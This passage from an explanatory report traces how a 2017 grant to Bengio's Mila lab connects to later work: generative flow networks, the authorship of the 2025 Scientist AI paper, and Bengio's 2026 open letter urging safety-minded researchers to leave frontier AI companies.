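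The training method behind his 2023 proposal, called generative flow networks, also has a loose connection to the grant. He had been working on it since about 2021. Such a network produces answers in proportion to how good they are. If one theory scores 9 and another scores 1, it produces the first nine times out of ten and the second once, whereas a system that maximises its score would always produce the first. This makes the method well suited to considering several theories at once. Precup, who shared the 2017 grant, introduced it with Bengio and three colleagues in 2021. However, their main example was the search for new drug molecules, so safety was not the purpose of the work, even if the grant paid for some of it.

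Few people linked to the 2017 grant are involved in this later work. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI has 13 authors. Only Bengio is known to have received money from the grant, and none of the 13 wrote any of the three papers traced to it. Sören Mindermann worked on the Scientist AI paper, *Managing extreme AI risks* and the first International AI Safety Report, but he did his doctorate at Oxford. There are some links to the Mila of 2017. Krueger and Maharaj co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*, and Iulian Serban, who helped write a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, was then a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, working on chatbots. Riehl reported that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, where the organisation began.

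Open Philanthropy had hoped that Bengio's students would carry an interest in safety into their later jobs. In October 2026 Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He told them that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, but that when ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much."
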